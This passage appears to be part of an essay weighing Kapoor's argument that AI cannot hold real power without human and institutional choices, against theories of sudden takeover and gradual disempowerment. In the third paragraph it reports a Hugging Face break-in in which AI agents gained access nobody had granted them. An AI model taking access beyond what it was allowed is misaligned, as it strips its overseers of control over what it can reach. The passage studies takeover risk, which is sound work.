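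In a podcast episode summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor argued that even capable systems can't exercise real power without human and institutional choices. He also doubted that current AI was on track for general intelligence, but his argument about power doesn't depend on that forecast.

The evidence from hubs mostly supports him. Fraud software can stop payments because banks and shops let it, and cloud customers decide whether an agent may act without approval. If people keep making these choices carefully, an AI will find it especially hard to gain power by cutting others off, because a lasting cut-off requires more authority than watching does.

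The Hugging Face break-in is a partial exception, because nobody at the company had chosen to give the agents the access they gained. The break-in shows that institutions don't decide everything an AI can reach, though there is no public evidence that the agents turned this access into lasting power.

Kapoor's argument works better against theories of sudden takeover than against theories of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people will choose how much to delegate, but worry that competition will put those who delegate less at a severe disadvantage.
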